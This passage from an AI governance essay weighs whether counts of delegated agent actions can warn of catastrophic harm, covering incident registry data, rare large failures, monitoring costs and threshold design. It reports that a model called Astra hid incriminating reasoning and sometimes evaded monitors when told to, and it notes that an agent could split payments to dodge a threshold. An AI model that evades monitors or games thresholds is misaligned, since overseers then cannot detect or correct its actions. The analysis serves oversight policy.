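In the stock model, these capacities affect the harm per unit of stock, which activity counts don't measure. Public documents can show that a company offers a monitoring tool, but not whether customers use it or how quickly they would recover. An authority could get better evidence from a direct test, such as asking hospitals or banks to switch off their agents for a day and recording which services stop.

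### No measured link to catastrophe

Nobody has measured how delegation relates to catastrophic harm, so a critic can fairly call any threshold arbitrary. The nearest evidence comes from Kumar and colleagues' registry, which has 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted. Among these, real harm had occurred in 8% of records on assistants, 24% on semi-autonomous systems and 54% on fully autonomous systems.

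Kumar and colleagues warn against attributing this to autonomy. Researchers usually report a vulnerability before it harms anyone, while news of fully autonomous systems more often starts with an accident. The percentages therefore depend heavily on how each case became public.

A warning can rest on a known mechanism before anyone has outcome data, as Callendar's warning about CO2 did. An agent can't empty a bank account it can't access, so wider permissions create more ways to do harm. But Callendar could also calculate roughly how much warming to expect from a tonne of CO2, and there is no comparable figure for the harm to expect from a million delegated actions. The mechanism linking antibiotic use to resistance was also well understood, yet consumption was a poor guide to when resistance would rise. For now, rising delegation justifies preparing and adding inexpensive safeguards, but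 not imposing a severe limit.

### Catastrophes without smaller forerunners

A catastrophe might also happen without smaller incidents that warn of it. Suppose agents cause a million small failures a year at $100 each, and there is a 1% chance each year of a failure that costs $10 billion. Each kind of failure adds $100 million a year to expected harm, but there is a 90% chance that ten years of records would contain only the small failures, and fixing those might not help prevent the large one.

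By the 3/n rule, three years without a catastrophe show only that catastrophes happen less than about once a year, however many billions of actions agents took in that time.

Exposure and permissions are visible before anything has failed, which is an argument for counting inputs. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends testing for dangerous capabilities and setting thresholds before deployment where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also acknowledges that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are poorly understood. Input counts can warn only of catastrophes that become more likely as delegation grows. If a catastrophe came from one decision inside one company, or from an ability that nobody had tested for, the number of delegated actions might not change beforehand.

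### More delegation with better oversight

Delegation can grow safely if oversight improves fast enough, so a fixed limit on actions would penalise the companies that had done the most to make their agents safe. The monitoring table partly reduces this problem because it includes only consequential actions and shows the failure rate per action. If that rate stayed low for long enough, the authority could raise the exposure threshold.

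The failure rate also depends on oversight. In an OpenAI simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. If monitors had caught 80% of the predecessor's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, the flags would have halved without any improvement in behaviour.

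OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra really is better at staying within its limits, and most of the evasion happened when it was instructed to evade. Still, a falling rate is convincing only if a separate check shows that detection hasn't got worse. Few governments could run such a check today. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

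### The cost of limits

Limits on delegation could block useful work, including work that makes other systems safer, such as finding security flaws. But crossing a threshold doesn't have to trigger a limit. In the monitoring table, agents lose some freedom only after failures, and only for particular actions.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it monitors. If consequential actions accounted for 5% of an agent service's computing, monitoring only those would add about 1% to the total. But a monitor that ignores routine steps could miss a harmful sequence made up of them.

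For stronger measures, the decision rule needs figures that nobody has. Suppose a pause would stop a million actions worth $2 each, and would prevent $50 million of the damage from a serious failure if one were coming. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of that failure is above 4%, but no current count can show whether it is 4% or 0.04%. Companies would also have a reason to keep actions below the threshold. An agent could split a $1,500 payment into two of $750, and neither would count as consequential.
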